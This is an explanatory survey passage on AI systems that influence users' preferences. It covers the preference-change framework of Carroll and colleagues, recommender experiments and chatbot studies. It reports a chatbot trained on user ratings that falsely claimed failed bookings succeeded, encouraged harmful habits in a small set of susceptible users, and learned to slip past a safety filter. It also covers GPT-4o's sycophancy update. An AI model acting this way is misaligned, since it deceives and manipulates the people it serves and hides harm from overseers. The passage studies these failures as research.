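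In the main example, an AI runs a feed for a man called Bob. At each step it either shows him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or does nothing, in which case he returns to his old self. Bob rates the two actions differently depending on whether he is a conspiracy theorist at the time.

| | The AI does nothing | The AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | +10 | −100 |
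| His preferences as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Each row applies to every step, even when Bob has the other preferences. The original Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them, and the conspiracy theorist wants to keep seeing them even if he recovers. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 30 by the original preferences and −300 by the conspiracy theorist's. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout scores −300 by the original preferences and 300 by the conspiracy theorist's. Bob's problem is therefore what Carroll and colleagues call *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

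Suppose the AI scores each step by the preferences Bob holds when the step begins. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because the original Bob judges it, and each later one scores 100. Showing him conspiracy theories totals 0 over two steps, against 20 for doing nothing, and 100 over three steps, against 30. So converting Bob scores higher in any plan longer than two steps. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have much the same objective, since they add up clicks and each click comes from the user as she is at that moment.

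Whether the AI influenced Bob depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with one that always does nothing, and they call θ's course under inaction its *natural evolution*. A policy influences the person if it makes θ evolve differently, and an objective creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy influences the person. Drift is part of the natural evolution, so an AI that only keeps up with it doesn't influence the person. Side effects on θ count as influence, whether or not they help the AI achieve its objective. A feed has to show something, so the choice of what counts as doing nothing is partly arbitrary.

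Russell warned in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a system built in the obvious way to satisfy users' future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. The 2024 paper illustrates this with Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does. She ends up eating badly and is sincerely content, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

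### The same numbers with a different story

One could conclude from the table that the AI should convert Bob, since he suffers once and gains at every step afterwards. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes rewards at different times can be added together, and that a point awarded by Bob before his conversion is worth the same as a point awarded by him afterwards. Philosophers dispute both assumptions, and Carroll and colleagues cite Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), among other works.

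Bob himself may also be able to manipulate the numbers. If the original Bob knew that the plan ran for ten steps, he could put his objection at more than 800, and conversion would no longer be worthwhile. The conspiracy theorist could respond by doubling his own rating to 200. The original Bob would then need an objection of more than 1,700, and neither would have a reason to stop raising his number.

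A second story uses the same four numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. In this state, she rates a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised, she rates it at +100 and wants to be nudged even on days when she won't feel like it. Many people who would protect Bob from his feed would let the trainer nudge Diana, though others would find that paternalistic. No formula based only on the states, actions and rewards can both protect Bob and nudge Diana, because these are identical in the two problems. Carroll and colleagues grant that a fuller description might distinguish the two cases, but they doubt that designers could write everything relevant into the rewards.

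### The reluctant poet

An AI that scored every step by Bob's original preferences would leave him alone. Hibbard's 2012 agent evaluated the future in much the same way. But the result depends on when the designers learn Bob's preferences. If he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the best policy is to feed him conspiracy theories forever, and to convert him again if he stops believing them. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Measuring his preferences again every few months may not help, because he will ask for more conspiracy theories. A therapy chatbot with this objective could keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the user endorsed on the first day, even if he would later have questioned them on his own.

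Scoring by the initial preferences can also drive a person away from them. In the paper's example, adapted from one in Parfit's book, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but once he lives as a poet he hates it and rates every step at −10. By his initial preferences, the AI should get him writing and keep him at it. The AI has no incentive to change his preferences, but they change because he lives as a poet.

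Scoring each step by his current preferences would leave Derek alone. This rule therefore suits Derek and fails Bob, while scoring by initial preferences does the reverse. It is debatable whether leaving Derek alone is right, since he accepted in advance that poetry might make him unhappy, and a friend who respected his ambition might push him a little.

Both failures can occur in a cooperative cooking task much like those researchers use to test assistance games. Carroll and colleagues describe this example but don't run it as an experiment. A person and a robot make soup, and each soup needs three onions and one plate and earns 25 points. The person also gets θ points for every onion she handles and 1 − θ for every plate. Doing either job makes her like it more. Handling an onion moves θ halfway to 1, and delivering a plate moves it halfway to 0.

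Suppose she starts at θ = 0, so she enjoys only plates. If she came to enjoy only onions, each soup could give her up to three points of enjoyment instead of one. A robot that scores outcomes by her current preferences therefore has a reason to block the plates until she switches to onions. A robot that scores outcomes by her initial preferences has a reason to stop her from touching onions, even when she is walking past the pile and carrying one to the pot would help the team.

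### Why planning less far ahead is no cure

Bob is safe from an AI that plans only one or two steps ahead, and some researchers had argued for building short-sighted systems for this reason. Others had found influence in systems that plan a single step, or had suggested that longer plans would remove some of it. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating the effects of a longer plan. A longer plan lets the AI try forms of influence that take many steps, such as teaching someone a difficult idea, and gives it more time to make up for any reward it loses by influencing them. But it can also bring later harm into the AI's score.

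Clickbait is an example of that later harm. A user rates it above real news when she clicks on it, but then loses trust in the recommendations and rates everything lower. An AI that plans one step ahead serves clickbait to any user who still trusts it. An AI that plans further ahead serves news, because losing her trust would lower its later scores. It serves clickbait only at the last step of its plan, when there are no later scores to lower. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

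Theorem 1 of the paper gives a condition under which every optimal policy changes the person's preferences. It applies to problems with two reward functions and no randomness, where a single action, available in some state the AI can reach, permanently switches the person from the first function to the second. Each step is scored by the person's preferences at that step. If some policy earns a higher average reward per step over an endless run after the switch than any policy can earn without it, then every optimal policy makes the switch when the planning horizon is long enough.

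The theorem holds because the AI loses reward only once, when it changes the person's preferences, and gains reward at every later step. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he recovers when the feed stops, but the same reasoning applies to him. Compared with doing nothing, converting him loses the AI 110 in reward at the first step and gains it 90 at each step after that. The theorem's condition is easy to meet, since it requires only that the person would be easier to please with the other set of preferences.

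Another example in the paper shows how hard it is to choose a safe planning length. Doing nothing is worth 1 per step. Influencing the person is worth −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step, as if she were slowly tiring of her new taste. An AI that plans one step ahead can't exert this influence. With a plan of two to five steps it can, but doing nothing is worth more in total. Influence is worth more for plans of six to fifteen steps, and from sixteen steps on doing nothing is worth more again. A designer who cut the plan from twenty steps to ten as a precaution would create an incentive to influence the person.

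### Eight ways to keep score

Every objective has to settle whose preferences score each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, and all of them fail somewhere.

| Objective | Which preferences score a step | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the ones the person holds at that step | converts Bob in any plan longer than two steps |
| Final reward | the ones she holds at the end | converts Bob even in a one-step plan, because only the converted Bob gives a mark |
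| Initial reward | the ones she held at the start | keeps a converted Bob converted; makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural-shifts reward | the ones she would have held at that step without the AI | still makes Derek a poet, since left to himself he keeps his ambition; never rewards improving on the natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | the ones she holds at that step, but the AI may not alter how they evolve | in most of the examples, permits only inaction |
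| Myopic reward | the ones she holds now, for the present step alone | serves clickbait; gives up the benefits of planning |
| Privileged reward | one set that the designers consider correct | leaves the designers to choose it, and can push her away from it, as with Derek |
| ParetoUD | every set she could come to have, each compared with inaction | often permits only inaction |

Like Armstrong's repair for learning processes, the natural-shifts objective refers to what would have happened under a default. Armstrong's default protects the learner's estimate of a reward function. In the natural-shifts objective, the AI already knows the reward functions, and the default determines which of them to use.

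Final reward lets the AI influence the preferences by which it is judged, even though people often judge an experience best once it is over. In Derek's case, the AI's best policy is to push him to write at every step except the last, so that the ambitious Derek returns and approves of all the poetry. Carroll and colleagues see an approximate resemblance between final reward and the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them. A chatbot trained this way can learn to win approval by flattery or by leaving things out.

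### A policy that every possible self accepts

The last objective in the table comes from a standard that Carroll and colleagues call *unambiguous desirability*. A policy π meets it if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as high as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

EU_θ is the expected total reward when θ scores every step, and π_noop is the policy of inaction. Several policies may qualify, so ParetoUD selects one that can't be improved for any θ without becoming worse for another. ParetoUD allows influence as long as every possible self approves of it. A ban on all influence would rule out tutors and therapy chatbots, which exist to change people.

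In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies, because by his original preferences, each conspiracy theory he sees scores 110 less than doing nothing. Diana's trainer has to keep quiet for the same reason. If no useful policy qualifies, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

The set Θ contains every self that any policy could produce, so the test counts the preferences of selves who need never exist. Suppose the feed could also offer a local news page that the original Bob values at 20 and the conspiracy theorist at −150. The conspiracy theorist would rather be shown nothing, which he values at −100, so local news fails the test, even though he would exist only if the AI turned Bob into him. An AI with more ways of changing people can produce more selves, each of which could veto a policy.

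The standard can also approve policies that look wrong. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and rates his day at −1. The AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three, and since he always drinks one unit less than he aims for, he then drinks two. ParetoUD selects this policy because, judged by each of his possible sets of preferences held fixed, frightening him is at least as good as doing nothing. But the anxious Charlie who now aims for three rates his day at −5, worse than before the AI frightened him. Carroll and colleagues mark this policy as hard to assess.

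### The case for keeping θ fixed

A defender of the 2016 game can accept all of these examples and still keep θ fixed. θ could describe what a person values across whole histories, including how her tastes come about. For example, it might include the fact that Bob doesn't want a feed to change his mind for him. Carroll and colleagues prove that a fixed θ of this kind is mathematically possible, since any DR-MDP objective can be rewritten as an ordinary MDP with one unchanging reward function, by adding the whole history to the state and giving the total as a reward at the end. In an assistance game with such a θ, the AI can't alter θ, so the argument about the average posterior applies again. An AI that wasn't sure whether Bob would object to conversion would have a reason to find out first.

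Some apparent changes of preference also aren't changes in what a person values, as with Armstrong's example of hunger. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to treat a change of belief as a change of reward, and they mention an objective that scores outcomes by what a person would think if her beliefs were correct. Bob has come to believe things that are presumably false, so this objective would protect him and disregard the preferences he has as a conspiracy theorist. A fixed θ can therefore handle the paper's main example fairly well. The examples of Derek and Diana are harder, since neither is mistaken about any fact.

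Carroll and colleagues reply that rewriting the objective doesn't help anyone choose it. If the designers add θ to the state and read off the reward at each moment, they get the real-time objective, under which the AI converts Bob. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that a single true reward function lies behind a person's changing ones, and argue that designers couldn't recover it if it did. One way to try would be to correct the person's feedback for every bias, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to do this. The other would be to put her in a state in which she could speak for all her selves, but the philosopher Roderick Firth, who described such an ideal observer in 1952, required it to be omniscient.

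The defence is right about the formalism, but it moves the difficulty into the human model. A robot that receives −100 from one Bob and +100 from the other needs a rule for what to infer about the fixed θ from each rating. If the rule trusts both equally, the robot will treat the conspiracy theorist's enthusiasm as evidence that Bob wanted this all along. Armstrong told Shah in 2020 that nearly all the difficulty lay in this rule, and the DR-MDP examples support his view. Theorists still find it useful to assume that the assistant can't change people's preferences. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, including Russell, did so in 2026, two years after Russell co-wrote the paper on influence.

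Some evidence from psychology supports the defender. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people have several layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values such as security or achievement. The deeper layers change slowly. People often keep a goal while changing how they pursue it, so Alice's wish to be healthy may outlast many requests for fast food. A fixed θ could stand for the deepest layer. But abstract values guide choices without fully determining them, and a robot that knew only that Alice values her health and her freedom still wouldn't know whether to order the burger.

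Other findings in the review challenge the game's assumption that preferences are fixed. After choosing between two options, people tend to like the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preferences were weak. They favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes it by its survival rate than by its death rate, though the odds are the same. If choosing changes what a person likes, then the choices the robot learns from also change the preferences it is trying to learn. An office worker who makes two paperclips to signal a mild preference may care more about paperclips afterwards, even if the robot only watched.

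### Targets other than preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject aligning AI with preferences, whether fixed or changing. They note that Russell's *Human Compatible* already listed preference change among the difficulties of aligning AI with what people want. In their view, people build their preferences out of reasons and values, and rational choice theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. They think learning a reward function suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. An assistant with a broad range of tasks should instead follow the standards that go with its role, as a good human assistant does, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

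This approach would handle Bob and Diana better than any of the eight objectives. The publishers and readers of news feeds could agree that a feed shouldn't draw people into conspiracy theories. The AI would then gain nothing by converting Bob, because his ratings would no longer set its target. People who sign up for a personal trainer expect it to nudge them, and the four numbers leave out that information about its role. The approach doesn't remove influence altogether, because AI systems can also change the preferences of the people who negotiate the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their arguments as a research agenda, not a decisive case.

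Standards also change over time, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises alignment methods for treating them as fixed. It considers personalisation a version of the same mistake, because a personalised assistant aims to satisfy the preferences it currently infers. Carroll and colleagues model one person, but this paper studies whole populations, where the effect of alignment depends on how strong it is, how fast conditions change, how people are connected and how much they differ.

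Kanwal and Tran propose treating alignment as a control problem, in which designers regulate how an AI affects the way a person's preferences change over time. They want those changes to be coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation, empowering, and endorsed by the person on reflection. Carroll and colleagues had noted that a DR-MDP can't directly express preferences about how one's preferences change, and these criteria address that gap.

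Requiring Bob's endorsement wouldn't be enough to protect him, because the conspiracy theorist endorses his own conversion. The protection therefore depends mostly on the requirement that he be well informed. The proposal also asks designers to manage people's preferences, which the robot in the 2016 game can't change. Kanwal and Tran argue that designers have no choice, because any system that structures people's interactions will shape what they want, and that schools and public health campaigns already do so on purpose. But Bob's feed would be more dangerous than a school if it were scored by his later ratings, because it could then raise its score by steering him toward the tastes that were easiest to satisfy.

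## Trained recommenders and chatbots that influence their users

The example of Bob and his feed is hypothetical, worked out in a table of numbers. A system that would gain by changing people may never learn how to do it, so only experiments can show whether ordinary training finds such policies. Researchers have run these experiments on simulated users since 2020. OpenAI has described a related failure in a product that hundreds of millions of people use, and several groups have measured how real people change after talking to chatbots.

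None of the systems in these studies is an assistance game. Each one either maximises something its designers can measure, such as clicks or thumbs-up ratings, or follows an instruction to persuade. A robot in the 2016 game would treat a rating as evidence about θ, and would lose information by forcing it. Manipulation by a system that maximises ratings shows what training can produce when the argument about the lever doesn't apply, so it doesn't refute that argument. The studies of real people are relevant to a different part of the game, the assumption that a person's preferences stay the same while a machine is helping her.

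### Users who become easier to predict

A program that predicts what people will click can become more accurate by modeling them better or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learner meant to optimize only its immediate performance starts changing its audience in this way.

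In one of their tests, an agent chooses at each step between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. Because the agent's discount factor is 0, it should always defect, and ordinary training produced agents that did. Converting Bob similarly brings a loss now and makes things easier later.

The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a learner at once and, at intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Agents trained this way often cooperated, especially in large populations with short intervals. A copy that had just cooperated had an extra point when scores were compared, so it tended to survive. Selection therefore favoured behaviour that raised later rewards, even though each copy still ignored future rewards.

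Even without a population, a simple learner with a discount factor of 0, which should make it short-sighted, ended up cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three runs out of five. It usually repeated its last action, so cooperation mostly earned it 0 and defection −1/2, and its estimates of the two actions' values ended up about equal. An AI that plans only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, but a designer may not get such an AI by setting the discount factor to 0.

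The third experiment simulated a toy news site, where a recommender chose the top article for each visitor and tried to predict what the visitor would click. Krueger and colleagues built two effects into the simulation. Seeing a topic at the top of the page made visitors more interested in it, and how often visitors came back depended on how much they liked the top article. They measured the change in interests by the cosine distance between each group's initial and later interests, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. They measured the change in the audience by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

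With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but the audience also changed faster, and visitors' interests changed both faster and further. At equal accuracy, population-trained recommenders caused more change than the others above 60% accuracy and less below it. In a typical run, only one type of visitor was left after a few hundred steps, mostly because the other types had stopped coming, not because they had changed their minds. Hibbard's fixed list of the people whose values count was meant to prevent a similar effect.

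Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that a learner that invests in one group of users leaves before it can benefit. In the small tests, this reduced cooperation almost to the ordinary level, although one combination of settings still produced it up to 20% of the time. The remedy did not work on the news site.

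The experiment shows that the training method can change what a system does to its users even when the objective stays the same. That could affect an assistance game too, since systems such as AssistanceZero also learn their policies by training. The experiment can't show how easily real readers change, because the researchers programmed the simulated visitors' preferences to change. It also can't show whether a robot that estimated what was good for its users would hold back from influencing them, because the recommender had no such estimate.

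### A penalty for moving preferences

Two years later, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to predict such changes before deployment and to train a recommender to avoid them (*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, 2022). Three of the four researchers who introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016 worked on the paper.

In their simulation, a user's preferences are a direction on a circle, and she values items more the closer they are to that direction. The recommender shows her a list, and she picks from it in the noisily rational way. She then moves towards preferences that she expects the recommender to satisfy more easily, while trying not to lose too much as judged by her present ones. This rule comes from a 2021 economics paper. The researchers made users choose less erratically in two regions of the circle, which makes users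 there easier to please. All users started outside both regions.

The recommender has no direct access to users' preferences. A neural network learned how those preferences change by training on 7,500 recorded histories of ten steps each, which contained only the lists and the users' choices. It predicted preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules.

To tell harmful changes from harmless ones, the researchers chose two reference points. These were the preferences a user started with and the "natural" preferences she would have developed if the site had shown her items at random. They used each of these, along with her current preferences, to score the items she picked. A recommender that has changed people's preferences to its own advantage will score well by their current preferences and badly by the other two. The penalised recommender maximised the sum of all three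 scores, which amounts to combining three of the eight objectives that Carroll and other colleagues compared in 2024.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
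| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty moved nearly all users' preferences to one spot on the circle, in the opposite direction from their natural drift. The short-sighted version pushed preferences the same way, but less strongly. The long-term recommender without a penalty scored highest of the four when judged by users' current preferences, but its items had about zero value under their initial preferences and negative value under the preferences they would have developed without it. Adding the penalty kept users' preferences much closer to both of those.

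The penalty lowered engagement, scored by users' current preferences, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight loss, but it is about 30%, and a company that depends on engagement would probably not accept it. The penalised recommender's high total is unsurprising, since it was trained to maximise that total.

On a real site, designers can't look up users' true preferences, so they would have to train and test recommenders on a learned model of users. The penalty still worked in that case, giving a true total of 15.52 against 3.36 without it. But the learned model greatly overestimated the unpenalised recommender, putting its total at 7.17 and its score by natural preferences at 1.48, when the true score was −1.83. The model ranked the recommenders correctly, but a designer who looked only at the estimate for the unpenalised one could have concluded that it did no harm.

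The researchers chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they say that not every real site will be like this. The result covers only simulated preferences. Like an assistance-game robot, their method infers preferences from choices by assuming how people choose. Unlike the 2016 robot, it also predicts how the system's own actions will change the person. A robot in a game where θ can change would need that prediction, but in this study even a good prediction understated the harm.

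### Chatbots that single out a few users

Companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from chatbot users for free, which makes them tempting to train on. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate the users and supply the ratings. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on the conversations that earned especially good or bad ratings.

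The chatbot learned harmful behaviour in all four kinds of conversation tested, often within a few rounds of training. When users talked about personal problems and wanted approval for a destructive habit, it encouraged them. When a booking failed without the user seeing it, the chatbot claimed success or tried to talk the user out of the trip. It played down the risks when users were unsure about a harmful step, and it agreed with users' political views however extreme they were.

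The false booking raised ratings by changing what the user believed. The encouragement and the political agreement told users what they already wanted to hear, which raised ratings without necessarily changing users' beliefs or preferences. The advice about risky steps is most like Bob's feed. A simulated user who took the step had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot got higher ratings by getting her to take it. Williams and colleagues concede that this last set-up is unrealistic.

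In these first runs, every user would reward bad behaviour. The researchers then made the conversations about personal problems more realistic by dividing the users into two groups, one that rated harmful encouragement highly and one that rated it badly. The first group's background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were in this group, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the context and encouraged them in harmful habits, while it gave the other 98% appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions did not mark the first group as gullible.

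Standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, often didn't detect the change. The chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored the same as before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer would have seen better results from a chatbot that was still harmful.

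The second was a filter, in which another language model read the conversations and removed those it considered harmful before the chatbot trained on them. The researchers tried four versions, and filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. With a filter, the booking chatbot stopped claiming success and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. In other settings, a chatbot trained only on borderline conversations still produced clearly harmful ones.

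If an assistance-game robot knew that some users approve of bad advice, it would learn little about θ from their thumbs-up and gain nothing by earning one. The experiment suggests that a machine can learn to identify such users, but it can't show that a robot would correctly infer why they approve. A robot that took every rating as sincere would behave much as this chatbot did. The filter's failure also counts against the proposal by Laidlaw and colleagues to let a language model judge chatbot assistants.

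No real people took part in the study by Williams and colleagues, who argue that a small minority of susceptible users is plausible. They cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to convince real evaluators that wrong answers were right.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

About five months later, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that caused a similar problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day. According to its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

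The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory, and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the release checks included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call". It had trained the model partly to earn users' approval, and then relied partly on their approval to judge that the model was ready.

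The users were real, and the account gives good reason to think that flattery improved the ratings they gave. It includes no measurements of whether their beliefs or preferences changed. It also cannot separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, and only the company has the data.

One of the first remedies OpenAI announced was to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help against flattery that people later regret, as it does against clickbait. It would not protect Bob, because becoming a conspiracy theorist leaves him very satisfied in the long term. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when users like the model.

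Recommenders on live platforms can also learn from users in ways nobody intended. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a good cause. The campaign changed users' behaviour, the recommender learned from that change, and people kept using the platform more after the campaign ended. The researchers measured engagement, not preferences, and attribute the lasting effect to the recommender's adaptation, so users may just have been seeing content that suited them better, with no change in their preferences.

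### How far one conversation moves people

In the simulations, the designers decide how easily people change. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how easily real people change their views in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, about 4,000 participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. Nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. Control participants chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

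The AI moved opinions further than all four groups of humans did. It beat ordinary survey workers by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. After practising against the AI for about eight hours, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human.

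The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested behaviour in their fourth experiment, giving each participant a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

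When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision made about four and a half months later.

These systems were following an instruction to persuade, so the study measures what they can do, not what training would lead them to do unasked. The conversations mostly changed people's opinions, and since the effect grew with the number of factual claims, changes in belief probably account for much of it. A person can change her mind about a policy while still wanting the same things, so the result is compatible with a fixed θ. The theorem about permanently switching someone's preferences requires a lasting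 change, but the effect of a single conversation, with a median length of 14 minutes, decayed to about a seventh of its original size. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

### Weeks of conversation

Studies that follow people for longer mostly ask how they feel about the AI. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) surveyed people weekly for five weeks about their attachment to an assigned chatbot and their dependence on it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots had information about the user from a survey or earlier conversations, and others had none. Over the week, repeated use changed how competent and useful people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, more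 than personalisation did. Every group talked to an AI, so the study has no comparison with people who didn't. Akbulut and colleagues also found that asking an AI for advice can affect how willing people say they are to ask other people.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of a changed preference. Working with OpenAI, the researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they liked. At the start and the end, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose a human. The analysis covers 981 people.

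| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI: start → end | Would choose a human: start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The impersonal group used the same chatbot for the same month and hardly changed, so neither the passage of time nor familiarity with ChatGPT explains the shift. The groups started at different levels, and the researchers corrected for this. They enrolled 2,539 people but excluded many who missed tasks or surveys, so the results describe people who were willing to keep up with the study. The people who changed most tended to have had conversations in which the AI validated their feelings, but Shi and colleagues did not deliberately vary the amount of validation, and people who were already turning towards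 AI may have prompted more of it.

In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to tell an AI or a human stranger about an emotional experience, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Talking to the AI had this effect even on people who had asked for a human, although they did not generally rate the conversation more highly than people who had talked to a human.

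All of these are statements about whom people would choose, and the researchers did not check whom they later turned to. It is also possible that nobody's underlying preferences changed. After five minutes with the AI, people thought it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. Someone who has always wanted a kind listener may have learned only that a chatbot can be one. An assistance game could represent her with a fixed θ if it allowed for her not knowing beforehand how good each option was.

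That reading is harder to apply to the finding in the title of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). The researchers followed people through 12 sessions over three weeks. If a flattering chatbot makes conversations with friends less enjoyable, it has changed how much a person values something she already knew well. In a DR-MDP, this counts as a change in θ, whatever the cause. It would also make the chatbot look better by comparison, so a system rewarded for being chosen would earn more reward. The study doesn't show that any system was trained to cause this change.

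Measuring influence on a wider range of preferences also requires knowing how much people change anyway. *HorizonBench* (2026) provides a start. It surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks about 52 everyday preferences, from food to attitudes to risk, and compared their ratings before and after events they had planned, such as a new experience. It counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings that person had linked to it moved by three points or more on a seven-point scale. The study does not isolate the effect of an AI. Asking the same questions of people randomly assigned to use an assistant or not would give an estimate of influence in the DR-MDP's sense.
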